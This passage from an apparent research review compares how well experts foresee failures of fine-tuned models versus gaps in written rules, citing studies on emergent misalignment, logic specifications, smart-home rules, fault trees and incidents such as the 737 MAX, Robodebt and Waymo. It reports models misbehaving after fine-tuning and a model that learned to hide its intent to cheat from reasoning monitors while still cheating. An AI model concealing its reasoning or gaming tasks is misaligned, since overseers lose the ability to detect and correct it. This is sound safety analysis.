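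For each pair of topics, the two rates fell close to a single line after the probit transform that Miller and colleagues used for accuracy. The line accounted for at least 90% of the variation (R² ≥ 0.9) in all 14 pairs in the paper's main comparison, even though each line covered models from several families.

These figures describe how well a line fits results that the researchers already had. To see how well it predicts new results, they left out one model at a time, drew the line from the other four, and used it to predict the missing model's rates on the second topic. For this they calculated

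R² = 1 − Σ(zᵢ − ẑᵢ)² / Σ(zᵢ − z̄)²,

where zᵢ is a transformed rate for the missing model, ẑᵢ is the prediction and z̄ is the average of that model's transformed rates. A perfect prediction scores 1. A negative score means that the predictions were worse than using the missing model's own average every time.

| Behaviour | Tests on a left-out model | Median R² | Tests with a negative R² |
|---|---|---|---|
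| Unsafe advice | 50 | 0.67 | 7 |
| Sycophancy | 40 | 0.94 | 0 |

The predictions were very good for sycophancy but uneven for unsafe advice. For example, when the researchers trained OLMo-3-7B on bad advice about extreme sports, the slope of its line for medical questions was 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models. Suppose a developer expects a slope of 0.5 and has seen unsafe answers to 50% of sports questions and 16% of medical ones. If more training raises the sports rate to 84%, she will expect the medical rate to reach about 31%. With a slope of 0.16, the medical rate would reach only 20%.

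Even with an accurate line of this kind, a developer cannot foresee what training will do. Someone can draw the line for medical advice and home repairs only after thinking to test medically trained models on home repairs and measuring several of them. Before the winter of 2024–25, no one had a reason to ask a model trained on insecure code whom it would invite to dinner, so no such line existed. The prediction also requires the new model's rate on the training topic, which the developer can measure only after fine-tuning the model. The line can save her some tests on familiar topics, but she cannot use it to learn which other topics to worry about.

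Developers often use techniques that limit how much fine-tuning can change a model. Mukherjee and colleagues also found that these techniques mostly reduced misbehaviour on other topics only by making the model learn less on the training topic, contrary to the reasonable expectation that they would keep bad behaviour from spreading. Restricting the changes to the last three layers did make unsafe behaviour spread less for a given amount of learning, in all ten pairs of topics, but it made little difference to sycophancy.

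Forecasters also have to know how the answers will be judged. Of 547,156 answers about medicine and home repairs, 25.4% were classed as unsafe under the researchers' own instructions, and 4.3% as misaligned under those from the original insecure-code experiment. The lines had similar slopes under both standards, but a forecast of the rate that was right under the first could be far too high under the second.

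### Failures that researchers predicted first

Researchers have sometimes described a failure of training before anyone observed it. In goal misgeneralisation, a system learns a goal that earns a high score in training but differs from what its developers wanted. In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues explained how this could happen. Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated it in 2022 with a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the trained player often ran past it to the end.

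This was a success for theory, but the researchers designed the game so that the failure could occur. They knew from the theory what to look for, but not how often it would happen in systems built for other purposes. Nor did anyone use the theory to predict emergent misalignment, although the sceptical referee thought that it explained the result. Betley and colleagues replied that the insecure-code model didn't seem to pursue any goal and simply misbehaved in many unrelated ways. The warning that training can generalise badly was correct, but it was too broad to prompt a developer to check whether a coding model had begun to praise Nazis.

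Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it to see whether a model plans to cheat. In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported that when they penalised a model for reasoning about cheating on programming tasks, it learned to hide its intentions and went on cheating. They warned developers not to train directly against such reasoning.

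A developer who has read that report has good reason to expect the same effect in another model. But extending a known result to a new system is easier than foreseeing a new kind of failure.

### Forecasting ordinary experiments

Emergent misalignment became famous because it was surprising, so it may make expert judgment look worse than it is. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested forecasts of more routine results. They took pairs of competing methods from conference papers and asked specialists in language processing which had done better on a set of standard tests. Five specialists judged each of 45 pairs, spending about nine minutes per pair. About two-thirds of the 25 specialists had published on the topic they were judging.

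| Forecaster | Correct out of 45 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five experts | 22 | 48.9% |
| Best expert on each topic | 27 | 60.0% |
| Trained system | 29 | 64.4% |

Random guessing would get 50% right, so the experts' majority vote did no better than that. But with only 45 pairs, their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 34% to 63%, and the system's seven-pair lead could be due to chance. The figure for the best experts is too high because the researchers chose them by their scores on these same pairs.

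The trained system was a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on 6,000 earlier comparisons and connected to a search tool for older papers. It scored 77% on the full test of 1,585 pairs, which is much stronger evidence of its ability. The researchers asked for each prediction twice, with the methods in opposite orders, and counted it as wrong if the two answers disagreed. Guessing at random each time would therefore have scored 25%. GPT-4.1 scored about 52% before the fine-tuning, so it probably had some ability too, although the paper describes such results as no better than guessing.

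Complicated mathematics was one thing that misled the experts. When the more mathematical method in a pair had done worse, they often chose it anyway, while the trained system usually chose the better one. The system's success shows that the descriptions of the methods contained useful information that the experts failed to use, at least within nine minutes.

More recent models can also estimate the size of an effect without special training. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to predict how 269 changes to machine-learning programs would affect the programs' scores. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, predicted the direction correctly for 82% of the changes, and its predictions had an R² of 0.49 with the actual results. The weakest, Kimi K3, predicted the direction correctly for 69%, with an R² of 0.13.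 Accuracy depended heavily on the task. For Opus 5.5, R² was 0.94 for a program that detects abusive comments and 0.39 for one that identifies dog breeds.

The researchers report that all five models underestimated large changes. They fitted a line to Opus 5.5's predictions as a function of the actual results and got a slope of 0.61, so an actual change of 2 units corresponded to a prediction of about 1.2. But an uncertain forecaster should make cautious predictions. If its predictions are right on average at every size, this slope equals R², which would be 0.49 here. By that standard, Opus 5.5's predictions were slightly too bold, as were those of the other four models.

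No people made predictions in that study, so it cannot show whether the models were better than experts. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared various models with 24 experts on a related skill, choosing experiments for eight research problems. A separate AI system ran each experiment and reported the result. Opus 5.5 matched the best human attempt's score with less than half the computing time. But participants saw each result before choosing the next experiment, so they could do well by learning quickly from failures they had not predicted.

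In all of these studies, the forecaster also knows what the researchers will measure, so a person comparing two methods does not have to imagine which tests might matter. With the insecure-code model, thinking of the right test was the hardest part. An expert asked directly whether the model would become more malicious might have said there was a fair chance, but a developer would have had to think of the question herself.

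None of these studies asked experts to forecast the effects of a new written rule. Researchers could find an organisation that has tried out a rule, such as a new refund policy, but has not yet reported what happened. They would mix the real consequences with invented ones and ask people who write such policies to rate how surprising each would be. A second group would do the same for a model fine-tuned for the same job. Until someone runs such a comparison, the surprise at emergent misalignment is evidence against experts' ability to foresee what training does, but it does not show that they would have done better with a rule.

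## How well people find the gaps in written rules

Someone reading a written rule has an advantage over an expert forecasting the effects of fine-tuning, because the rule already exists and the reader can see all of it. When researchers tested people on logical specifications, home-automation rules and lists of possible faults, the participants still overlooked a good deal in each, although even young children can find loopholes in short everyday instructions.

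### Why rules have gaps

In a 1958 article, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. A general word has clear cases and doubtful ones, and no definition can remove all the doubtful ones in advance. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart called this property of rules "open texture", a phrase he took from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann.

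Hart gave two reasons why written rules leave gaps. People who write rules cannot know every combination of facts that will come up, and they have not decided what they would want in the cases they did not imagine. (Anthropic's constitution gives a similar reason for relying on judgment.) If a child brings an electric toy car to a park that bans vehicles, somebody has to choose between quiet in the park and the child's fun, and the rule's author never made that choice. A reader therefore can't work out the author's answer from the wording. But she can still foresee the gap, because she only has to think of a toy car and notice that the rule doesn't settle the case.

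Lon Fuller, replying to Hart the same year, argued that even a clear case can cause trouble. He imagined people who want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but whoever wrote the ban on vehicles was probably not thinking of memorials.

Frederick Schauer described this kind of mismatch more generally in *Playing by the Rules* (1991). A rule uses a category as a stand-in for a purpose, and the category rarely fits the purpose exactly. A restaurant might ban dogs so that nobody disturbs the diners. The ban is over-inclusive because it keeps out quiet dogs, and under-inclusive because it does nothing about a customer who shouts into his phone.

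A reader can find where the ban covers too much by thinking of different dogs and asking whether each would disturb anyone. But to find where it covers too little, she has to think of disturbances that have nothing to do with dogs, and the wording doesn't help her do that.

More gaps appear when several rules apply to the same case. Twenty rules make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. At one minute each, a reader would need just over three hours to check the pairs and another 19 hours to check the groups of three. Most combinations will be harmless, but a reader can't know which ones without checking them. A 21st rule would add 20 pairs and 190 groups of three.

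### What a program can check

A computer can do much of this work. The refund shop's longer sign has three lines: no refunds after 30 days, faulty goods may come back within a year, and no refunds on sale items. If the only facts that matter are the time since purchase, whether the item is faulty and whether it was on sale, there are 12 kinds of request, and a program can apply all three lines to each.

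| Item | Within 30 days | Day 31 to one year | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, full price | No line applies | Refuse | Refuse |
| Sound, on sale | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Faulty, full price | Refund | Contradiction | Refuse |
| Faulty, on sale | Contradiction | Contradiction | Refuse |

The program finds three contradictions and one case that the sign does not cover. A person would probably resolve two of these four problems without noticing, by assuming that the shop gives refunds on sound, full-price goods within 30 days and that the line about faulty goods is an exception to the 30-day limit. She might still miss the contradiction over faulty sale items.

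A program could also list what a learned classifier does with all 12 kinds of request, but the classifier would give an answer for each, so the list would have no contradictions or blanks to show the owner where to look. With explicit rules, a program can find these problems without anyone having to imagine the requests that cause them.

The check covers only the facts specified in the program. The customer who was in hospital until day 34 falls under "refuse", and the program doesn't flag her request because hospital stays are not among those facts. Adding that fact would double the number of cases to 24, but somebody has to think of adding it. A program also can't check whether the answers in the table are the ones the owner wants unless he writes down his purpose as a second formal statement to compare with the sign, and he would have to get that statement right too.

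### Approving rules that allow a loss

Robotics engineers often write such statements in formal logic, partly because they expect others to be able to read and check them. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested this expectation with 62 people, some of whom already knew formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems.

STL stands for signal temporal logic, a notation for requirements that extend over time. G[0,20](p) means that p is true at every moment from 0 to 20, and F[0,20](p) means that p is true at least once in that period. An invented specification for a robot playing capture the flag might be

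G[0,20](not next to an opponent) ∧ F[0,20](at the flag),

where ∧ means "and". A robot that obeys this will avoid its opponents and reach the flag. But to win, it must also carry the flag home, and the specification allows it to stay where it is. To notice this, a reader has to think of a plan that obeys the rule and still loses.

Participants learned the rules of a simple grid version of the game in which the opponents never moved, and practised with feedback. Each then judged 30 specifications drawn at random from a set of 60. For each one, they decided whether every plan that met the specification would win, some of those plans would lose, or no plan could meet it. They earned $0.67 for each correct answer, on top of a fixed payment.

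Participants got an average of 13.6 of the 30 right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among three options would give 33%. However, half of the 60 specifications were valid, so a person who approved every one without reading it would have done better, scoring about 50%.

Participants judged valid specifications correctly more often than not, but they misjudged specifications that allowed a loss more often than not. The difference was large (1.12 standard deviations). Siu and colleagues suggest that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Finding such a plan would show that the specification allows a win, but not that it rules out a loss.

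Participants were barely more confident in their correct answers than in their wrong ones, with a difference of only 0.09 standard deviations. The 13 who said they knew formal methods well were very confident, but not significantly more so when they were right.

People who were more familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher. The rank correlation was 0.28, so familiarity accounted for about 8% of the variation in people's rankings. Scores did not differ significantly between specifications shown as formulas, indented English or decision trees, although people preferred the English. Since the English version contained no symbols, trouble with the notation cannot be the main reason for the low scores.

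Longer specifications did not lead to significantly more mistakes either, but all the specifications were short, at 17 to 49 symbols. Siu and colleagues thought a real robot would need much longer ones.

This is the most direct evidence that people miss gaps in explicit rules, since the rules were complete, the purpose was clear and every question had a correct answer. But participants could not run the robot and watch it, and hardly anyone checks specifications like this by hand for a living. Siu and colleagues suggest that practice at breaking rules might prepare people better than practice at writing them. They also reviewed 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that described such specifications as readable by people, and found that no paper had tested this on anyone except its own authors.

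### Trained readers

Trained people have done better on easier questions. Siu and colleagues report that Andreas Bollin and Dominik Rauner-Reithmayer tested students taking a course on specification, using a formal language called Z. The students were right about symbols 89% of the time, logical implications 79% and incomplete operations 63%. Recognising a symbol mostly takes memory. The questions about incomplete operations, where the students scored lowest, were the closest to a search for gaps.

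In an earlier series of studies, Ricky Vinter and colleagues found that computer scientists trained in Z sometimes reasoned about it as if it were ordinary language. They tended to treat a case as relevant if it used the same words as the rule, even when the rule did not apply. When a specification referred to real things, they relied on what they knew about those things rather than the logic. Years of experience predicted their accuracy better than type of training.

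People seem to make more mistakes when writing a rule than when reading one. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), by Ben Greenman and colleagues, reports tests of students and researchers who knew linear temporal logic, a related notation without clock times. Participants translated formulas into English, translated English into formulas, and judged whether a sequence of events satisfied a formula. They usually translated formulas into English correctly, but made many errors when writing formulas. The students normally worked with software that could have caught some of these errors, so they may make fewer in practice than they did in the test.

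One misunderstanding concerned the word "until". In this logic, "the alarm sounds until someone presses the button" is true only if someone eventually presses the button. Some people added "and someone eventually presses the button", which suggests they thought the alarm could otherwise sound forever. Their answers were still correct, because the addition doesn't change the rule's meaning. But a person with the same belief who reads a rule without the addition will wrongly think it allows the alarm to sound forever.

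Siu and colleagues reanalysed the questions about sequences of events and found a milder version of the bias in their own experiment. People were usually right about sequences that satisfied a formula but had more trouble with sequences that broke it. In one of the three groups, correct answers about the sequences that broke it did not significantly outnumber wrong ones. Judging a given sequence is also easier than thinking of a bad one.

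### Causes missing from a list

The people in these experiments were looking for something wrong, but readers of a long rule or a list of exceptions may not suspect that anything is missing. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied this in *Fault Trees*, using a diagram that divides a failure into general causes and then into more specific ones. The failure was a car that would not start, and the full version of the diagram had branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, mischief and "all other problems".

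*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports a study in which some college students saw a full fault tree for a car that won't start, and others saw a version with three branches removed. The students estimated what share of starting failures each branch they saw would cause. Anyone who noticed that the ignition was missing, for example, should have added its share to "all other problems". The paper also gives results for professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience.

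| Group | Branches removed | People | Share given to "all other problems" | Share if they had allowed for the missing branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | None | 93 | 7.8% | |
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 29 | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 26 | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | None | 13 | 6.0% | |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 16 | 21.5% | 44.1% |

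The last column is the sum of the shares that people with the full tree gave to the missing branches and to "all other problems". The students whose tree had no battery branch had presumably all heard of flat batteries, but they gave most of that branch's share to the causes that were still listed.

Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as ordinary people, but their figures suggest the mechanics did a little better than that. With the same three branches missing, the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to "all other problems" ((21.5 − 6.0) / (44.1 − 6.0)), compared with 16% for the students. The study included too few mechanics to be sure of the difference. Still, even the mechanics failed to account for more than half of the missing share.

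A second study by the same researchers found the same effect, and people who saw the shortened trees also thought a car was less likely to fail to start at all. Sixteen years later, *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) again found that people did not transfer the full share of the missing branches. Russo and Kolzow tested three explanations: people could not think of the missing causes, were unsure which branch a cause belonged to, or trusted the diagram because of its apparent source. The first explanation had the broadest support, and uncertainty about the branches sometimes contributed.

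A mechanic who gives too little weight to the ignition could still explain how it fails if someone asked him about it directly. Similarly, the doctors in the pneumonia project knew how hospitals treated asthma but may not have thought of it until they saw the learned rule.

Experts can also leave out a cause that affects several branches at once. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, one fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because the electrical cables for the plant's safety systems ran close together. If each cooling system failed independently in one of every 100 emergencies, all five would fail together in one of every ten billion. An analyst who listed the five failures separately and missed the shared cause could have believed a figure like that.

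These results do not support either side of the popular claim. Someone who tests a classifier with a list of abilities can overlook a missing ability just as easily as someone who writes a rule can overlook a missing exception.

### Rules that run a house

Many people now write "if this happens, then do that" rules for their lights, locks and heating. Each rule is short enough for anyone to read, so most problems come from timing and from interactions between rules. Suppose Bob has one rule that locks his door at 7 p.m. and another that unlocks it when he comes home. If he returns at 8 p.m., the second rule unlocks the door and no rule locks it again until the next evening.

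*Toward user-centric feature composition for the Internet of Things* (2015) argues that even experienced programmers find such rules hard to reason about, because nothing in the program shows how the rules relate to each other. It suggests grouping related rules into larger units so that people can see what state the system is in and what can happen next.

McCall, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested whether users of smart-home devices could recognise troublesome combinations of rules in *Towards Usable Security Analysis Tools for Trigger-Action Programming*. They surveyed 447 people, 273 of whom took this part of the study. Each person read the definition of a pattern, saw an example, and then chose which of four sets of rules contained it. Someone guessing would be right 25% of the time. The researchers tested some patterns a second time with different rules.

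| Pattern | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Different triggers start the same action | 83% | |
| Rules trigger each other in a loop | 81% | 47% |
| A rule ignores that an action takes time | 52% | 15% |
| Rules cause opposite actions at the same time | 51% | 48% |
| One rule triggers another | 37% | |

Each person saw only four of the 13 patterns, so each figure comes from about 84 people. The large drop for loops between the two tests suggests that success depended as much on the particular rules as on the pattern. On the second test of slow actions, people did worse than they would have by guessing, so something in the wrong options must have misled them.

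People did not always know which patterns they had failed to understand. When the pattern was one rule triggering another, 58% said it was easy or very easy to understand, but only 37% found it. Participants had a definition of the pattern and knew that one of the four sets contained it. Bob has neither advantage when he reads his own rules, so he would probably do worse.

A pattern such as a chain of rules is not always a gap, because the owner may want it. For most patterns, fewer than a third of participants said they would always want to avoid them. Even for rules that cause opposite actions, only 41% said this. A program can find every loop and chain in a house's rules, but the owner has to decide which ones are mistakes.

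The other 174 people in the survey tried to describe what they wanted their homes to do by filling in the blanks in sentences. Their success depended heavily on the sentence's wording. For the goal of keeping the windows closed when it rained, 98% correctly completed "I always want…" or "I never want…", but only 37% correctly completed "… and … should always (or never) occur together". For a goal about the temperature at night, nobody correctly completed a sentence that began with "Whenever". A checking program compares the rules with sentences like these, so it could approve faulty rules if the owner had described the goal wrongly.

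Part of the confusion comes from the difference between an event and a state. Huang and Cakmak say in *Supporting Mental Model Accuracy in Trigger-Action Programming* that earlier work had neglected this difference. "It starts raining" is an event, and "it is raining" is a state. If a rule closes the windows when it starts raining, and someone opens one ten minutes later, the window stays open. A reader who thinks the rule keeps the windows closed while it is raining will not expect this.

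*How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming* (2019) tested how well 153 participants could predict what various rules would do. Half of the rules contained one of ten kinds of bug, and for most kinds, people found the buggy rules harder to predict. This weakens the idea that readers always know what a rule will do and are surprised only when that behaviour turns out to be unwanted.

People who see a rule fail may still find it hard to explain why. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Helping Users Debug Trigger-Action Programs*, had 30 people spend 84 hours in total repairing rules in a simulated house. The rules were nearly right. One set, for example, kept a room bright but sometimes opened the shades while people were asleep. Participants without special tools often could not fix the rules. Those with a tool that let them point out what should or should not have happened,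 and then suggested corrections to choose from, did significantly better.

*Empowering End Users in Debugging Trigger-Action Rules* (Corno, De Russis and Monge Rofarello, 2019) describes a program that highlights possible problems in a set of rules and simulates the rules one step at a time. In an exploratory study with 15 people, it helped participants identify and understand problems that were hard to find with existing systems. People may therefore anticipate the failures of explicit rules much better with a checking program, as long as the failures involve only things the program has information about.

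### Loopholes, and who applies the rule

All of these tests used unfamiliar notation, technical systems or an artificial game. People have far more practice with ordinary instructions, and seem more capable with them. Sophie Bridgers, Tomer Ullman and colleagues have studied loopholes, which are ways to do what someone said instead of what they wanted. For example, a child whose parent says to put the tablet down might put it on the table and keep playing.

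In experiments, adults reliably distinguished loopholes from both obedience and plain disobedience. They also expected other people to use loopholes mainly when those people wanted something different from the person giving the instruction and would face consequences for refusing. In separate studies, parents reported that children start using loopholes at around five or six. Between the ages of five and ten, children became better at inventing loopholes, and they expected less trouble for using one than for disobeying.

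To invent a loophole or find a gap in a rule, a person has to work out what was intended, what the words allow and how the two differ. If young children can do this, people's poor results with temporal logic can't be due to a general inability to distinguish wording from intent.

But a child with a tablet has only a few words to consider and knows exactly what she wants to get away with. She also needs only one loophole, and nobody counts the ones she misses. The experiments support the popular claim when the rule is short and the person has a motive to get around it. They give less reason to think that the rule's author, who has no such motive, will find the same gaps. A search for loopholes would also miss the hospital case, in which the customer suffered because of the sign and was not trying to exploit it.

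The effect of a rule also depends on how people apply it. In *An Experimental Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (2020), Noel Struchiner, Ivar Hannikainen and Guilherme Almeida asked people whether someone had broken a rule. They separately varied whether the person had violated its wording and its purpose. The cases included both of Schauer's kinds of mismatch, as well as ones where the wording and purpose agreed.

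Both a rule's wording and its purpose affected people's judgments, but the wording had more influence overall. People gave the purpose more weight when conditions favoured a quick judgment, and kept closer to the text when conditions favoured careful thought. A later study in 15 countries, by Hannikainen and colleagues, also found that people mostly followed the wording. This tendency varied considerably between countries and was stronger among legal experts than among other people.

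A reader who is sure that the shop's sign means no refund on day 34 will usually be right, but the assistant at the till may still refund the customer. To predict that, the reader would need to know something about the assistant. She doesn't need to know this when a computer applies the rule, although the computer will also refuse customers whom a sensible assistant would have helped.

Participants in these experiments judged cases that the researchers had already thought of. The results show that people can recognise a mismatch between a rule's wording and its purpose when shown one, but not how often people would think of one themselves.

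### Rules for language models

A document that tells a language model how to behave has all of these difficulties. It uses general words, each principle stands for a purpose, and dozens of principles can apply to the same request. Since no person could read through all the combinations, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues used language models to search for conflicts when they stress-tested published specifications.

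Each request posed a conflict between two values from a large collection. For example, a company might ask for advice on charging different prices in different regions, which sets its business success against fairness to poorer customers. Twelve leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered more than 300,000 such requests, and the researchers scored how strongly each answer favoured each value. The models' answers differed substantially in more than 70,000 cases.

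The researchers used disagreement between models only to decide where to look for gaps. Models from different companies may disagree because the companies want different things, and the researchers found consistent differences in which values each company's models put first. So to find gaps in a particular text, they compared models that one company had trained with that text in mind. They found that OpenAI's models broke its Model Spec most often where they disagreed most with each other.

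A single bad answer does not show whether the written rules have a gap or the model failed to follow them. Comparing several models' answers to the same request gives some evidence of which it was.

| Result for five models with the same specification | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| One breaks it and four comply | The text allows an acceptable answer, and one model failed to give it |
| All five break it | Perhaps two principles conflict, so that no answer can satisfy both |
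| All comply, but with very different answers | The text does not say which answer is better |
| Careful readers disagree about who complied | The text has more than one reasonable reading |

The second row is the easiest to overinterpret. Even if all five models often break the specification on the same request, that does not by itself show that the text is at fault, because models from one company share training data and methods, and their mistakes are not independent. If they were independent, and each model broke a perfectly clear specification 30% of the time, all five would do so on only 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.24% of requests. Shared mistakes can make that rate much higher. In the BERT experiment, 100 copies of a model all gave the same wrong answers to hundreds of questions that had clear right ones. Somebody therefore has to read the specification and confirm that no acceptable answer is possible,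 as the researchers did for some of the disputed cases.

The third row corresponds to Hart's open texture. One model might refuse a risky request outright, while another refuses but suggests a safer way to reach the same goal. If the text permits both responses, neither model has failed, but the developer may strongly prefer the second and never have written that down. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues call this a lack of detail in the specification and distinguish it from contradictions and ambiguities.

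The search also does more than a logical checker could, because a language model can put a hospital, a landlord or a sick child into a request without anyone listing these details in advance. But the requests all came from pairs of values, so the method would find few gaps that involve no conflict between values, such as a rule with an outdated date or a technical term defined too narrowly. The researchers suggest also starting from other topics and from safety principles, which would widen the search, but a person would still have to choose the topics.

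## Records of failures in deployed systems

Records of deployed systems describe failures that affected real people, and some include emails or legal advice written beforehand. These records can show that a failure happened and that someone had warned of it, but not how well people anticipate failures in general, because failures that someone foresaw and prevented are rarely recorded.

Suppose several engineering teams build systems with 100 flaws. The engineers foresee 80 of the flaws and fix 70, but their managers ignore the warnings about the other ten. Nobody foresees the remaining 20. If all 30 unfixed flaws cause failures, an investigator will find that someone had foreseen ten of the 30, or 33%, although the engineers had foreseen 80% of all the flaws. The investigator will also probably not count false alarms. If the engineers issued 2,000 warnings and only 80 identified real flaws,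 4% of their warnings were right.

A warning written before a failure is better evidence of foresight than a later memory, which hindsight bias may have distorted. A warning about which part will fail and how is also stronger evidence than a general warning that new software may be unsafe, which would fit almost any accident.

### Pilots and their automation

An airliner's flight management system follows rules that engineers wrote, and pilots train to use it. Sarter and Woods (1993, *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*) tested how well 20 airline pilots understood the system on the Boeing 737-300. Fourteen had flown the aircraft in regular service, and six were finishing their training for it. Each pilot flew a simulated one-hour trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco while the researchers set tasks and asked what the automation would do.

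Fewer than six pilots had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route. More than 14 had trouble with seven other tasks, most of which required them to know what the system would do in a less familiar situation.

| Question | Pilots who answered fully, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| How would you abandon a take-off at 40 knots? | 4 |
| Which two mode indications will appear during take-off? | 5 |
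| At what height does the mode for abandoning a landing become available? | 5 |
| What are the three ways to leave the approach mode once it is guiding the descent? | 3 |

The first question concerns the autothrottles, which control engine power. Below 64 knots, they push the throttles forward again after a pilot pulls them back, unless the pilot disconnects the autothrottles. Sixteen pilots left out that step. One of the four who included it thought it was just standard procedure and did not know what would happen without it.

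In another test, the researchers cut off the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, even though the guidance had disappeared from the display they were looking at.

Experience helped with some tasks. Five of the six trainees forgot at least once to switch on a mode after entering a new target, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots.

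The autothrottles would have done exactly what their designers intended, so this was a failure of forward simulation by trained users of explicit rules. Sarter and Woods built the test from problems they had found in a survey of pilots and while observing training, so the figures do not show how often pilots are confused in ordinary flight. Asking pilots what had already surprised them also let Sarter and Woods correctly predict which kinds of task would cause trouble. The more highly automated Airbus A320 still surprised pilots in a later simulator study.

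### The 737 MAX

In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in Indonesia and Ethiopia, killing 346 people. Both had flight-control software called MCAS, which lowered the nose when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. On both flights the sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

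The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. The US House transportation committee's final report of September 2020 describes two early signs of trouble. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator, and judged the result catastrophic. In December 2015, a Boeing engineer asked colleagues whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Boeing nevertheless assumed that pilots would respond to an unwanted activation within about four seconds.

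The engineer identified the weak point almost three years before the first crash, but raised it as a question. A question is weaker evidence of foresight than a prediction, because engineers designing an airliner ask many questions and most of the answers are reassuring.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in September 2019 that Boeing's tests had missed the problem because they simulated the unwanted nose-down movement but not the sensor fault that could cause it. A faulty sensor also triggers other warnings, so the pilots on the two flights had to deal with several alarms at once. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, classify the crashes as "system failures", in which parts that work as specified interact in ways nobody anticipated, sometimes after another part has failed.

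MCAS followed explicit rules, but the pilots on the first flight could not have predicted what it would do because they did not know it existed. Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manual.

After the first crash, the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates US aviation, estimated that without a fix the fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its life, or one every few years. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash came less than five months after the first. The regulator had foreseen this kind of accident but could not tell which flight would crash or when.

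### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a rule much simpler than MCAS. From 2015 to 2019, the government looked for people who had received too much in welfare benefits by comparing what they had reported with their tax records. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax records often gave only a yearly total. If a person did not supply other evidence, the scheme divided the total evenly:

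assumed fortnightly income = yearly income / 26.

Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights. Her yearly income is $26,000, which the formula averages to $1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit is $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar of income above $100, the scheme calculates that she was entitled to only $50 a fortnight. It therefore claims a debt of 13 × $450 = $5,850, although she reported her income correctly and owes nothing.

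Anyone who understood the benefit rules could work this out from the formula. It is also common, since many people claim benefits because their work is irregular.

The royal commission into the scheme reported in July 2023 that government staff had seen the flaw before the scheme began. In late 2014, officials and lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that calculating debts from averaged income did not fit the legislation. The 2015 cabinet proposal did not mention averaging or any need to change the law. In 2017, a tribunal member ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt, but the government continued the scheme for more than two years. In 2020, it announced refunds of about A$720 million.

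This is the clearest written prediction in any of these cases. The officials identified the rule and explained what was wrong with it before it affected most of the people it harmed. The failure surprised many people who received debt notices, but the government already had the information it needed to prevent it.

### Driverless cars and school buses

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals and stay stopped until it has finished loading or unloading. In autumn 2025, driverless cars operated by Waymo repeatedly broke this rule.

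A self-driving Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus on 22 September, then drove around it while students were getting off, according to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) from the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The regulator learned about the incident from a media report. Because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, it thought similar incidents had probably happened before.

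Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software already had a feature to keep the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. Afterward, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the way, and the car drove on. The defect affected 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 citations, but of no collisions caused by the defect.

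The feature had a sensible purpose, and each part of the system may have looked harmless on its own. The failure resembles the one in Bob's house, where one rule locks the door and another unlocks it. In its explanation, Waymo doesn't specify which parts of the software were learned, so the case is poor evidence about learning alone.

The citations date from 25 September to 14 November. At two million miles a week, that is about one citation for every 1.2 million miles. If failures were independent and occurred at this rate, a test drive of one million ordinary miles would have a 44% chance of missing the problem, since e^(−0.82) ≈ 0.44. The true rate was probably higher, because police do not cite every violation. A targeted test with a stopped school bus could have found the problem sooner, but someone would have had to think of testing this situation after a change to the predictions.

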